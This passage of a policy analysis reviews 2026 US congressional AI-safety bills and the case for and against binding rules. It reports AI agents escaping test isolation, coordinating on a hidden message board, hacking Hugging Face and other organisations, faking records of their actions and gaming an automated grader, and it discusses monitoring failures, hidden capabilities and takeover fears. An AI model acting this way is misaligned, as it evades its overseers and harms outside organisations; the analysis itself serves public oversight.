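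Cantwell's policy framework would make developers disclose loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Cruz described his aim as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats might not cover an agent that broke into other companies' computers.

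The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session. None seems to have followed, as Lau and colleagues mention neither a Senate text nor a markup in their review of November in Congress. Cruz was already hoping for common ground "in the next Congress", according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV that month. He will no longer be chair then. Cantwell, who objected in September, is next in line and may decide whether a new version gets a markup.

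### What counts as a reasonable precaution

Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean in the Senate bill. American courts have long used the word in negligence cases, which are lawsuits over carelessness. In a well-known 1947 ruling, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

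Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on safeguards that would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so the developer should spend the money. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the formula no longer requires the safeguards. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the risk from an unreleased model. Courts also consider industry custom, but only a few companies build frontier models, and competition could make all of them careless.

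The negotiators responded partly by narrowing the duty to catastrophic risks, which would leave fewer precautions to argue about. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, so that officials would have their own evidence. Neither measure would let a company know in advance how much safety is enough. Congress could solve that problem by having the Commerce Department publish detailed standards, though companies might then do only what the standards required. A general duty has the advantage that it can become stricter as safety methods improve, without a new statute.

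### Stopping AI that improves itself

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban recursive AI until federal safeguards exist. Recursive AI means AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input.

Under Khanna's bill, a new agency would write and enforce the safety rules. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. They could watch risky work as it happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers might report only every six months. Khanna's bill would also make it a crime to knowingly deploy "an unauthorized system", which implies that the agency would have to certify a model before release. Neither Common Dreams nor Crowell & Moring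 describes the certification tests or a way to appeal a refusal.

Individual employees could also face prosecution for deploying unauthorised systems or for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment. This would give engineers a good reason to refuse a reckless order. But safety researchers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The bill would need an exception for this work, or researchers could be punished for investigating the dangers it is meant to prevent.

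It would also have to specify how much human input is enough. The Associated Press reports that frontier models already write some of the code used inside the companies that build them. If a developer let a model design its successor and had one employee approve each step without reading it, the company could claim that a human was still involved. A useful definition would have to take into account whether the employee understood the changes and had time to reject them.

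Khanna announced the plan on 28 September. On 18 November Crowell & Moring still described it as a bill he planned to introduce. He has also co-sponsored the more drastic bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had written safety rules. Developers could then resume work but would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and the department would supervise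 the destruction of any superintelligent system.

Sanders and Casar propose much heavier penalties in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* than those in the other bills. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. Prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to imprison someone, but the government would not have to meet that standard to refuse approval for a company's model. The sponsors mention no appeal against a refusal in their summary, so the company would probably have to use the general right to challenge agency decisions in court.

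The summary gives no end date for the pause. Its length would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the head of the new department. A president could end the pause early by approving weak rules or prolong it by delaying them. Supporters of a pause see the extra time as an advantage. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the advocacy group Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that halting frontier development would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation.

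AP judged the bill unlikely to pass when it appeared, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. In early December Sanders was still arguing for it on the Senate floor, saying that AI development should be considered a national emergency. Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who will join the Senate in January, has published a framework that would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring.

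### Defining superintelligence

A ban that carries prison terms needs a clear definition of what it covers, and the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already changed theirs. Their early September summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor might have argued that models already on sale met that test. By the time they introduced the bill, their press release described AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The release appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

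The alternative test in both descriptions is whether the system could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This spares officials from measuring general intelligence. But no one could safely test for such a capability directly. Officials would have to infer it from smaller experiments, and a capable model might hide what it could do.

According to Crowell & Moring, the bill has more concrete criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to continue operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Officials could test for these more easily, but some current models may already meet them. The sponsors claim in their press release that AI models can hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI. The permanent ban could apply to models in use today if meeting any one criterion were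 enough. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer might escape the ban by removing one ability.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition covers only AI that meets three conditions. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed humans in most domains, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. "Most domains" and "plausibly" are vague here too, but the Risk Evaluation Act uses the definition only to direct the Energy Department's research and planning, so a mistake in applying it would waste some of the department's time. A similar mistake under the Sanders–Casar bill could put an engineer on trial, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair warning.

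Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The two crimes would be hard to prove in different ways, because building a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, while a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. To address this, the sponsors would have the new department, advised by a board of experts, monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, perhaps before a system became superintelligent. This oversight would help careful developers if the department told them clearly which test results would make a model illegal.

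### When a model misbehaves inside the company

Suppose a company develops an AI model that passes all its safety tests. The company doesn't sell the model, but its engineers use it to write software. A few weeks later, the model ignores its instructions and copies confidential files to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, and the engineers don't know why it happened.

A power to block releases would not help, because the company has not released anything. The Risk Evaluation Act's ban has the same limit, because it covers only deployment, which the bill defines as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". The Energy Department might have tested this model already, and it could demand information about the incident if it found out. But the bill would not require the company to report the incident, and the department could not order the company to stop using the model. The Senate's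 duty of care could apply if Congress extended it to internal use, although the reported versions concern the design of products.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the model's behaviour would probably count as a loss of control. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties, which would exclude this model. But the bill could also be read more broadly, because it applies the third-party condition to the company and defines the technology only by the cost of its computing power. A company that qualified because of its public chatbot might then have to obey an order about an unreleased model too. A start-up with no products would not be covered under either reading. The secretary must update both definitions by rule every year, so the department could settle the question without further action by Congress.

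The bill would be harder to apply to the Hugging Face breach, even though the breach helped prompt it. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The secretary cannot change that exclusion by rule. The government could argue that the test ended when the agent reached another company's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

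The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The copied files alone would hardly prove that. Khanna's auditors would be more likely to notice the incident because they would already be on site, though it is less certain what they could do about it. His temporary ban would apply if the model was improving itself without human input, but writing ordinary software under an engineer's direction would not be enough.

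The Sanders–Casar bill would give the government the clearest authority over this model. The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of capabilities such as unauthorised hacking, whether or not the developer planned a release. But the sponsors' summary includes no duty to report incidents. Unless the department's rules created one, its staff would have to find the copied files themselves by closely monitoring the company's internal systems.

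## The argument that voluntary safeguards are not enough

In 2026, AI models at several companies got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House cited these incidents in a letter dated 15 September, which urged Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries to advance AI safety legislation. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the letter with Trahan. The headline of Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* (2026) comes from Beyer's case for acting now.

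The letter and other statements by members of Congress supply most of an argument for binding rules, which has four premises:

1. Advanced AI models can cause severe harm. Beyer and his co-signers called the incidents "warning shots", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).
2. Companies' own tests and disclosures do not reliably reveal the danger. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, the same members reject reliance on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting".
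3. Competition discourages any one company from slowing down. Johnson, who thinks the companies can regulate themselves, accepts similar reasoning about countries. He warned that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).
4. Only an enforceable duty on every company will solve the problem. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," Trahan wrote on X, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

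A legislator can accept the danger without wanting binding rules. In May, Rep. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and other members wrote to the National Cyber Director about AI systems that find and exploit software flaws at a scale existing processes cannot handle. They asked him to bring government and industry together to coordinate their response (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Beyer and his co-signers go further in their letter because they no longer trust the companies' own safeguards.

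### The incidents behind the letter

The letter's main evidence is an independent review of the July attack on Hugging Face. In the review, published on 26 August, the research organisations Redwood Research and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examined the actions of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction.

OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, MeriTalk reported. Some tried to hide what they were doing. The reviewers found successfully faked records of agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, but described the faking as small-scale. OpenAI did not know about the attack for roughly a week.

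Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. The agents looked for ways to trick the automated system that marked their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face as part of that search, although nobody had told them to.

Beyer and his colleagues added that "OpenAI is not alone", citing disclosures by Anthropic and Meta about agents that had left test environments and hacked other organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*). The company had failed to detect the incidents for months, according to an August letter to Johnson from the Office of Rep. Casar.

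### Whether a failed test endangers the public

These incidents damaged organisations outside the laboratory that had not agreed to take part in the tests. Companies test models partly to discover dangerous behaviour before customers encounter it, and a failure contained within the laboratory would not by itself show that the public was at risk.

Reps. Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee said an OpenAI agent reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June, according to *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. They also alleged that AI agents gained unauthorised access to the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department. They argued that these acts would be serious cybercrimes if a person had committed them.

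None of these accounts describes deaths or damage on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. Supporters of binding rules argue that a model able to break into a technology company could also break into a hospital or a bank. This is plausible because many organisations use software with the same weaknesses. But an intrusion at Hugging Face does not show whether an agent could keep a hospital's systems offline for days, or would ever try to. The agents were also working on hacking problems, which few ordinary customers would give them, so the incidents are better evidence that models can break into systems than of how often they would do so in everyday use.

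Ajeya Cotra, one of the review's three authors, was much more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra had studied the evidence closely, but this was a personal judgement, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how close a takeover is. She also argued that capabilities were advancing so fast that there might be no further warning before it was too late. Beyer and his co-signers gave the same reason for urgency. If they are right and Congress waits for proof of catastrophic harm, it will act only after the harm has happened.

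### What companies notice and what they disclose

The claim that companies can't reliably detect dangerous behaviour has strong support, and it means that even an honest company may fail to disclose an incident. OpenAI missed the attack for a week and Anthropic missed its three incidents for months, although both were running the tests themselves. Twenty-nine House Democrats asked OpenAI in August about a news report that some earlier tests had run with monitoring systems disconnected, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

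It is harder to judge how fully companies report what they do notice. OpenAI and Anthropic announced these incidents themselves, and OpenAI invited the outside reviewers. A defender of voluntary safeguards could fairly say the system worked, since Congress learned what it needed to know without a federal AI law.

Voluntary disclosures reveal only what companies choose to disclose. If two companies each had five incidents and only one published them, that company would look more dangerous and might regret publishing. Requiring both to report would remove that disadvantage. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's example may have encouraged Anthropic to be open, or Anthropic may have searched its old tests only after OpenAI was embarrassed.

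The public record also appears to be incomplete. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. Gottheimer, Lieu and Foushee complained that OpenAI had not given timely notice of the intrusion into the Australian portal. In September Casar called OpenAI's answers to his questions "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs, and he objected to the limited scope of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026)). Some logs might help other attackers, so a company could have good reasons to withhold them, but at present it decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough.

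Outside review also has limits. The three reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because reading the records by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, expects future investigations to be harder. A statute could give reviewers more time and a right to see the records, but they would still need a trustworthy way to read them.

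The companies' openness weakens the case against them only a little. It shows that they don't hide everything, but it also revealed long delays in detection, which are the best evidence that their own safeguards are unreliable.

### Competition and the calls for a slower pace

The passages that Trahan's office published from the letter concern safety failures and do not mention competition. People in the industry have made the argument about competition more directly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that the race to develop self-improving models might lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that his resignation largely motivated the safety bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating.

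Competition could discourage caution, as an example with invented figures shows. A company is deciding whether to spend three more months testing a model. If its rivals keep releasing products, the delay will cost it $2 billion in lost business. If every company has to wait, it will lose only $200 million. If the company thinks the extra safety is worth $500 million, it will accept the delay under a common rule but won't wait voluntarily while its rivals release products. Its rivals may make the same calculation, and then no company will wait, although they would all prefer a rule that made everyone wait.

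Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development of frontier AI, to allow more time for safety measures and independent evaluations. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN. Reuters reported that Amodei had earlier signed a letter with more than 1,100 technology employees asking the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast AI advances.

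Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said on 9 September that his company was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He said it would work towards global standards as well, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

These statements fit the argument about competition, since a company that feared losing ground by slowing down alone would ask for a rule that bound its rivals too. But they have other possible explanations. Established companies may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or they may support legislation early to influence the text. Lehane's plan also includes "industry-led standards", which might be much weaker than what Beyer's co-signers want. The Associated Press noted in December that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

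After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had slowed some research while it improved its security and monitoring. A company can therefore slow down without a law, at least for a while after a public embarrassment. Johnson's answer to the executives was that "if they want to slow it down, they should". Voluntary restraint would be enough if one company were able to wait while its rivals carried on, but the company in the example was not.

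Competition probably makes caution harder but not impossible, and the leaders' statements modestly support this view. Internal documents could test it better, for instance by showing that a company cut its safety testing short because a rival was about to release a model. Democrats will be able to subpoena such documents from January, when they take control of the committees.

### What a federal duty would have changed in July

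OpenAI had tried to keep its agents isolated from one another and off the internet. Both barriers failed, and the company did not notice. These failures are well established, but they do not show that any particular bill would have prevented the attack.

According to Casar's letter to Johnson, the model escaped through a previously unknown security flaw. No statute could have specified where that flaw was. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit might have exposed the weak monitoring before July, but only if OpenAI had committed to stronger monitoring in its safety plan.

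The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened the week in which the problem went unnoticed, because the clock starts only when a developer has reason to believe that something has gone wrong. House Democratic committee leaders have similarly asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. A company with poor monitoring could comply and still report an incident months after it happened. An emergency shutdown power also depends on someone first detecting the emergency.

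A rule designed around the July attack would require developers to watch test agents while they run and to keep records that the agents cannot alter. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the investigations. Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to track agents and monitor their actions. But WLRN describes the results as guidelines, which companies could ignore unless another law made them compulsory.

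Beyer and his co-signers called for "robust monitoring and independent oversight". They asked House leaders to take up dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, and others that were ready for committee consideration. The FRONTIER Act could only have been in the second group, so if the House had passed only the approved bills, it might have left developers without independent oversight. But Johnson cancelled the last day of votes that week, and members left for the election recess a day early.

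The word "only" in the last premise is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Companies could agree among themselves to test for longer and let outsiders check this. But a company could leave when the agreement became expensive, and rivals who jointly delay their products may face an antitrust suit. Sen. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, prefers a middle course in which the industry works out its own rules, with consequences for companies that break them. Congress could then put some of those rules into law.

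A group of Senate Democrats wanted a statute for a different reason: companies need predictable treatment from the government. The Trump administration had used export controls to restrain Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. The senators complained that it had done so with little public transparency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. They argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) that a fair process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". This argument doesn't depend on distrust of the companies, so it may appeal to legislators who find the other arguments too hostile to industry.

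Some supporters of binding rules want Congress to investigate before it decides on the details. In Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, dozens of organisations and academics blamed the lack of legally binding standards for putting people in unnecessary danger, but their immediate request was for an investigation. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congress could learn from such an inquiry whether July's problem was bad test design, careless monitoring or something in how OpenAI trained its models, each of which would call for a different rule. Investigating first would delay any rules, which matters a great deal if Cotra is right about the next warning.

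### Why supporters want different laws

Republicans who support action tend to treat frontier AI as a security problem that the government should be better equipped to handle. Hawley said the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he would like "a little more process around it". He has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, whose conduct he called "reckless". Obernolte told a hearing that the July attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and cited it as a reason to give the office more resources.

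Democrats focused on safety put more weight on independent checks that the public can see. Trahan defended the FRONTIER Act by saying it would put responsibility in the Commerce Department, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Gottheimer, also a Democrat, would give the job to the National Security Agency, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Cantwell wants strong federal standards and independent testing. Saxena reported that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, thinks disclosure and outside audits could advance quickly because both large developers and safety advocates support them.

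Progressives, who are reluctant to take the companies' word, find that overlap less reassuring. Casar and Rep. Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, want chief executives to "answer questions under oath", according to the Office of Rep. Casar. In December Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as evidence that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Nvidia sells chips, so its troubles are weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model. Warren's argument depends on a broader distrust of powerful companies, which better safety tests alone would not remove. Casar and Ramirez also warned that AI could displace millions of workers, a harm that none of the audits in the FRONTIER Act would address.

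## The argument that federal rules would be premature or harmful

Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls the House floor until January, used to be more open to legislating on AI. At a technology forum in March 2026 he said that "inaction is unacceptable", as Mueller reported in *White House doubles down on AI bill* (2026). He wanted a single national framework, but he also warned the government to resist "the siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. By September, when the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, he was arguing in interviews that Congress should not hurry.

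### Whether Congress knows enough

Common Dreams reported that Johnson told CNN on 13 September that "Congress is obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it. He wanted any regulation to be a partnership with the companies. He said Congress should resist imposing an emergency moratorium because "it's got to be done right" (Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

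His argument assumes that good rules require detailed knowledge of the models, which developers have and members of Congress lack. It also assumes that models change faster than Congress can amend a law, so an early statute would probably regulate the wrong things and remain in force anyway. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the second point about technology in general, arguing that policies for fast-moving technologies "must not be set in stone".

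Few members of Congress could design a frontier model, a medicine or an aircraft. Congress regulates medicines and aircraft by setting a goal in the statute, such as that a medicine must be safe and effective, and leaving the technical rules to an agency that employs scientists. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the same arrangement for AI. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

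Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Sen. Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Delegating the details to experts addresses Johnson's objection but raises another about how much power unelected officials should have.

Expertise also doesn't guarantee good motives. Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would put safety ahead of the share price. Several of the experts Johnson wanted to defer to, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, were also asking the government for help. Johnson could reasonably answer that they understand their models but not the economy or national security, though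 this weakens his case for leaving the rules to them.

Johnson's warning about haste is harder to dismiss. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that Congress and the White House acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. But much of their response was spending, and it is easier to spend money in a hurry than to define a dangerous model. Congress could learn a good deal by waiting, such as which audits find real problems.

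Waiting would be less attractive if frontier models became harder to control in the meantime. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that as models become more powerful, it is getting harder to oversee them and to understand "why they're doing what they're doing". If she is right, a Congress that waits two years will know more about today's models but may be less able to supervise those released by then.

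Congress could also act early and make the law temporary, which would force members to revisit it. Obernolte and Trahan gave up this simple protection against their own mistakes when they dropped the June draft's three-year limit from the FRONTIER Act.

### How courts would treat the experts' rules

Delegating the details became riskier in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, that doctrine had required courts to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view, but they don't have to follow it.

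This could matter for the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't define "loss of control." The Commerce Department might decide that a developer has lost control whenever an agent leaves its test environment, however briefly. A developer fined for not reporting a ten-minute escape could argue that the phrase means a lasting loss. Before 2024, a court might well have upheld the department's reading as reasonable. Now judges would choose the reading they thought best, and the department's engineers would have to persuade them. Courts in different parts of the country might disagree for years.

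Congress can reduce this problem by explicitly giving an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright*. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and explained its decision properly. One sentence letting the under secretary define "loss of control" by rule would give the department's definition much more protection in court. *Loper Bright* also concerned the meaning of statutes, so courts should still give weight to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a model can break into a power station's computers.

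Explicit delegation has limits too. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A court might not let the Commerce Department block a model worth billions of dollars under a vague instruction to keep AI safe. Congress would have to decide for itself whether the government may stop a release, but that is mostly a political choice about how much risk to accept, which developers are not specially qualified to make.

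Relying on judges, as Cruz prefers, would address his main concern, which is restraining officials. It would not satisfy someone who shared Johnson's concern, because judges generally know no more about AI than legislators do.

### China and the American lead

Johnson said in the CNN interview that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). He also said that a moratorium was impossible because "China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He is claiming both that rules would slow American companies and that the delay would be long enough to change who leads. He did not estimate the length of the delay or the size of the lead in the remarks that CBS News and TheWrap reported.

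Whether rules would slow the companies depends on what the rules require. Under the FRONTIER Act a developer doesn't have to wait for permission to release a model, and most of its engineers could keep working while others dealt with the auditors. The Act's very large developers have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If compliance cost one of them $100 million a year, which is only a guess, it would add about 3 per cent to that spending, a real cost but unlikely to make the developer fall behind.

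Reviews before release could take more time. Warner's board would have a model for 45 days, and the National Security Agency could take up to 60 under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill. Much of that time might overlap with the developer's own testing. The reported terms of both bills concern release, so a company could apparently use the model internally during the review, including to help build the next one, while its customers waited.

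The second claim depends on the size of the lead. If American companies are six months ahead and a review delays a release by 45 days, they are still four and a half months ahead. If companies had to wait for each review to finish before starting work on the next model, four reviews would use up the whole lead. If they could keep working during reviews, every model would arrive 45 days late, but the delays would not add up. If the lead were only a month, a single review could put China ahead, at least in products on sale.

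The objection is much stronger against the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, which has no end date, than against incident reports and annual audits. Chinese developers would eventually overcome any American lead if they kept working, so supporters of a long pause need either an agreement with China or a reason to think that losing the race matters less than the danger. Johnson tends to answer calls for regulation by attacking a moratorium, although the main House bill does not contain one.

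Johnson is also not worried about a slowdown that the companies choose themselves. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, told them to regulate themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", CBS News reported. But if all the leading American companies slowed down for six months, China would gain just as much whether the delay was voluntary or compulsory. Johnson could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown at any time, while Congress might take years to repeal a bad law. This is a good argument for temporary powers, such as the FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders, but it does not rule out legislation.

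Senate Majority Leader John Thune, also a Republican, thinks Congress can deal with the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race", Reuters reported. Some rules might protect the American lead. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make large developers explain how they secure their model weights. A Chinese company that stole the weights would get the model without paying to train it.

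Chip exports may matter more to the race than any of these safety duties. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Johnson supports adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. He therefore accepts binding rules that cost an American company money when their purpose is to slow its Chinese customers.

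### Small companies and large ones

Johnson warned in March against "smothering the whole marketplace with red tape", Fox News reported. Some compliance costs are similar for companies of any size, so they burden small companies most. This raises a second worry, that large developers might support regulation because it would keep competitors out.

OpenAI's lobbying gives some grounds for suspicion. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured Capitol Hill to promote a plan for federal oversight that included compulsory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. But a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, and the industry was not united. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted that the June draft drew opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. Those industry groups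 may represent many companies smaller than OpenAI.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Obernolte and Trahan promised to avoid "a one-size-fits-all approach that would slow innovation" when they defended their draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The thresholds reduce the problem but don't remove it. If an audit and its paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company just inside the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would pay about 6 per cent of its annual AI spending. A company just inside the top tier would pay 0.6 per cent, although it would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Companies in the bottom tier would need neither an auditor nor a verifier, so on balance the bill probably favours start-ups over the largest developers, though a growing company might dislike crossing into the middle tier.

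A small company with a very capable model is the hardest case for these exemptions. A start-up with 30 employees might find a way to train models with half the usual computation, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations to match a rival's model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶. Only the rival's model would exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶, so the start-up would not have to publish a release report or report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could not use the emergency power either, because it applies only to frontier models. The under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover the start-up's model, because the bill allows only increases.

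A law could instead cover any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as taking over industrial control systems without human help. Such a law would apply to the start-up. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it has the ability, and if every small developer had to pay for those tests, the cost objection would apply again.

The government could pay for a first round of tests on all models above a lower computing threshold, then impose the expensive duties only where it found a serious danger. CAISI could run the tests, though its present budget would not cover many. Most start-ups would lose little but time, though one with a dangerous model would face heavy costs. Small companies could reasonably be excused from routine paperwork, but not from incident reports or emergency orders.

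### Existing liability law and the SANDBOX Act

Johnson prefers to rely on lawsuits and voluntary measures. He told CNBC on 29 September that he hoped AI guardrails would be voluntary, and said product liability law already applies "directly", as Stan reported in *'I hope it's voluntary'* (2026). Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker. Several plaintiffs are using it against OpenAI, including the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, according to CNA's *US lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills*.

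Liability fits Johnson's view of Congress, because the threat of damages can make a company careful without legislators specifying safeguards. It works less well for catastrophes. A company with $50 billion in assets cannot pay for a $500 billion disaster, so it has little financial reason to worry about nine-tenths of the damage. Victims would also have to prove that a defect caused their injury, which could be difficult if an AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers on its own. Trahan has a bill to let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and so do Sens. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat (Crowell & Moring). The sponsors presumably doubt that existing law is enough.

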